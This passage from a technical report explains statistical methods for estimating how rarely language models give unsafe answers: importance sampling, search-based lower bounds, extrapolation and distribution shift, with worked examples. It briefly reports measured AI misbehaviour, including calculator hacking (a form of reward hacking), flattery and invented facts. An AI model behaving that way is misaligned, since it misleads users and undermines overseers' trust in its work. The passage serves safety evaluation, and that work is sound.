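Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could be 95% confident of catching every new kind that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 responses. They found no new kinds. Among a billion daily responses, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur more than 28,000 times.

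OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages for behaviours already on the list, and recommends adversarial testing and targeted analysis for anything rarer.

### Sampling from a less safe model

*Importance sampling* can reach rarer failures. The tester draws answers from a second model, the *proposal*, which fails more often than the model under test. Each answer x then gets the weight

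w(x) = p(x) / b(x),

where p(x) is its probability under the model being tested and b(x) its probability under the proposal. The estimate of the unsafe rate is the total weight of the unsafe answers divided by the number of draws. Its average value is

Σ b(x) × p(x)/b(x) = Σ p(x) = p(U), with both sums over x in U.

The estimate is therefore *unbiased* (correct on average) as long as the proposal can produce every unsafe answer that the tested model can.

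Suppose the tested model recommends mixing bleach and acid in one of every million answers, and the proposal does so in 10% of its answers. If the proposal raises the probability of each such answer by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. A thousand draws from the proposal contain about 100 such answers, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. This estimate is typically off by about 10%. Sampling the tested model directly would take about 110 million draws to be as precise.

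The best proposal is the tested model conditioned on U, because every weight then equals p(U) and a single draw gives the exact answer. But sampling from that distribution is as hard as the original problem, so testers look for a proposal that resembles it.

A proposal is risky to use if it fails in different ways from the tested model. For example, the tested model might also recommend mixing bleach and ammonia nine times in a million, while the proposal hardly ever does.

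| Answer | Tested model | Proposal | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach and acid | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.00001 | 100 |
| Mix bleach and ammonia | 9 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 90 | 0.0001 |

The true unsafe rate is ten in a million. In 9,999 tests out of 10,000, no ammonia answer appears and the estimate is about one in a million. In the remaining test, a single ammonia answer adds 90/1,000, raising the estimate to 9%. The method is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get a figure that is ten times too low. The tester can't detect the problem from the spread of the observed weights, which reflects only the answers that appeared.

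Limiting the weights makes the overestimates smaller, but the tester still misses the same failures. If the tester takes half the draws from the tested model itself, no weight can exceed 2, but the ammonia advice still has less than a 0.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws. If a kind of failure is absent from n draws, its rate under the proposal is at most about 3/n, and its rate under the tested model is at most about 3/n times the largest weight. The largest weight is never below 1, so this limit is no better than the one from direct sampling. Importance sampling can estimate the rates of failures that the proposal is known to produce often with few draws, but ruling out other failures at a rate of one in a million still takes about three million.

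### How accurate the estimates have been

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the five small models and 313 harmful requests described in the first section. For each model, they made less safe variants, some closer to the original than others. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the variant with the smallest estimated KL divergence from the ideal proposal. They also mixed some of the original model's token probabilities into the variant's, so that every answer the original could give remained possible.

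Angell and colleagues then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted draws per request with direct estimates from 10,000 ordinary draws. Most pairs agreed closely. In a second experiment, on flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour. They conclude that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate rates of around 0.0001 with 500 samples.

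That last figure is less certain than the general result, because 10,000 direct draws are too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000 reliably. They contain one failure on average, and a single failure gives a confidence interval from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. At a true rate of one in 10,000, direct sampling finds none 37% of the time, so the remaining direct estimates are almost 60% too high on average. The agreement is more convincing at rates of 0.1% and above, where the direct estimates are based on ten or more failures.

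Some of the reported rates are far below anything the experiment could check. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was five in a trillion. That could be right, or the variant may have missed the way Phi-4 would fail. Agreement at higher rates doesn't settle this, because missing a kind of failure that occurs once in a million answers would hardly affect an estimate of 0.1% but would make an estimate of five in a trillion far too low.

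The method also requires the probability that the tested model gives each answer, and the variants that Angell and colleagues used require access to the model's internals. Unlike the developer, an outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither, but can still count failures directly.

### Bounds that can only refute

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error. They treat the possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree, where each branch adds one token and has a known probability. A search program explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When a detector flags a partial answer, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch.

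The flagged branches do not overlap, so their total probability cannot exceed the probability of a flagged answer. The total is therefore a *sound lower bound*, which holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence. If the search misses flagged branches, the bound is lower but still valid. The argument assumes that an answer with a harmful beginning is harmful whatever follows, and that the detector classifies answers correctly. In three of the experiments, the detector was a list of forbidden words, which would also flag an answer that used one of them in a warning.

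One experiment tested Llama-3.2-3B on a request for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, enough for about 70 ordinary answers, direct sampling found no failures and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the failure rate. The search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million at a temperature of 1. This result would disprove a developer's claim that the rate was below 1 in 10 million for that prompt and those settings.

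The true rate could be anywhere between 0.4 in a million and 5.2%, which would not support a claim that it is below one in a million. A very small lower bound may mean that the model is safe or that the search missed unsafe outputs. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was about two in 100 trillion at a temperature of 1 and zero at 0.2, but neither figure puts an upper limit on how often Phi-4 fails.

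The same tree could in principle give an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of branches that lead to complete, safe answers and subtracting the total from 1. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, though, the program would have to find safe answers that together make up 99.9999% of the probability. This is possible for a yes-or-no reply, but not for a paragraph of advice, where the probability is spread over far too many wordings.

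### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

A developer can also measure failures where they are common and extend the trend. One way is to blend the tested model with a less safe version of it, token by token, in varying proportions. Suppose the blends give these unsafe rates on a prompt:

| Share of the tested model in the blend | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 1% |
| 80% | 0.1% |
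| 100% (extrapolated) | 0.01% |

The rate falls tenfold at each step, so its logarithm falls in a straight line, and extending that line gives a rate of 0.01% for the tested model. A few hundred draws could measure the first two rates, and a few thousand could measure the third.

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight up to the tested model, which no theorem guarantees. The line can bend for the same reason that importance sampling fails. Suppose the tested model has a second kind of failure with a rate of 0.05%, and blending in the less safe version does not make it more common. This failure barely changes the measured rates of 10% and 1%, and it raises the third only from 0.1% to 0.15%, a difference that a small sample could easily miss. The tested model's true rate is then 0.06%, six times the forecast of 0.01%.

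*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a method called RareTrap to measure how often random prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. RareTrap works up to these rare events through less extreme ones. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rare event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to those prompts and accepts only changes that keep the answer above the current length cut-off. From the resulting prompts, it again keeps the 10% with the longest answers, and repeats the process.

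The cut-offs in this test were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000, which gives an estimate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

The whole test took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced only one or two answers of that length. By the same arithmetic, estimating a rate of one in a million would take six rounds and about 5,500 prompts. Certifying that rate by direct sampling would take three million prompts, but would give a guaranteed limit instead of an estimate. The researchers checked the method against direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

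The procedure relies on a graded measure that leads towards the rare event. Length is ideal because a very long answer passes through every shorter length. Measures of harm may not lead to the rare event in this way. If careless advice and lethal advice come from very different prompts, selecting for carelessness leads the search away from the prompts that elicit lethal advice.

Jones and colleagues, whose elicitation probabilities appeared in the discussion of averages, extrapolate over prompts instead of models. They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The far tails of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes, so a curve fitted to the largest observed values can be used to predict larger ones.

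For example, suppose a tester estimates the unsafe rate on each of 10,000 prompts. A hundred prompts have a rate above 0.01%, ten of those have a rate above 0.1%, and one has a rate above 1%. If the pattern continues, about one prompt in 100,000 has a rate above 10%. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would then receive about 100 such prompts each day, although the test contained none.

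The forecast depends on accurate rates for the test prompts. Angell and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of one fixed, hand-picked harmful answer. A model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words, so this probability can be far below the true unsafe rate. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead.

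They tested their forecasts on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. If a share F of prompts has an unsafe rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

With F at 99.9%, for instance, 5,000 new prompts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one above τ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of the rewordings and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request on both sides. The predictions also covered only about twice as many prompts as the estimates used, whereas a forecast from 10,000 test prompts to a billion real ones covers 100,000 times as many.

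### When the prompts change

The unsafe rate measured for a fixed prompt stays valid as long as the model and its settings don't change, however often users send that prompt. An average over prompts shifts with the traffic, so a certified limit on it can stop holding. Suppose a tester draws three million prompts from current traffic, finds no failures, and certifies a limit of one unsafe output in a million. If one prompt in 10 million produces unsafe output half the time and the rest never do, the true average is 0.05 in a million and the limit is correct. Then a new feature makes that kind of prompt more common, and it grows to one in 1,000. The average rises to 500 in a million, which is 500 times the certified limit.

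A tester who knew how far the traffic had shifted could still set a weaker limit. If no prompt becomes more than M times as common as it was in the test, the average unsafe rate can grow by at most a factor of M. This is the density-ratio bound applied to prompts instead of outputs. In the example, M is 10,000. A developer cannot cap M, because users choose the prompts. If they send a prompt that was absent from the old distribution, M is infinite.

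*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* shows how much the choice of prompts can affect a measured rate. The open models it tested always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so each model's rates depended only on the prompts. Each prompt was a string of 40 tokens that a program assembled using a model's internal representation of its vocabulary. Changing the model that supplied this representation changed the share of answers that reached 20,000 tokens.

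| Tested model | Prompts built with the tested model | Prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the prompts. Mistral has a much lower rate than GPT-OSS on one set of prompts and a much higher rate on the other. The paper therefore treats a rate as a property of a model together with a prompt distribution, and warns against reading its figures as rates in deployment. The behaviour measured is wasting computing power, not giving dangerous advice, and people rarely type random strings.

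Rewording a request in ordinary language can also change the rate greatly. For the request where Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's rate at five in a trillion, one rewording had an estimated rate of 0.15%. This was the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so it shows how much the rate can change rather than a typical change. Direct sampling supported the high estimates, since the rewordings with the highest predicted rates produced harmful answers after fewer draws.

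Real traffic has changed less from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast misbehaviour before release by replaying conversations users had with an earlier model. They removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write its own, and counted the failures. According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, while the actual rate was 35.2.

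To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer both old conversations and conversations from its own deployment. Using old conversations changed each category's rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live service, including how tools such as web search behaved, so a tester could measure the wrong rate even with the right prompts.

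A factor of 2.5 is small compared with the differences in the table, but it comes from successive versions of one product with broadly similar users. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also measured behaviours with rates of a few per 100,000 or more. An average that depends on one prompt in 10 million could change by a much larger factor with no visible change in the rest of the traffic.
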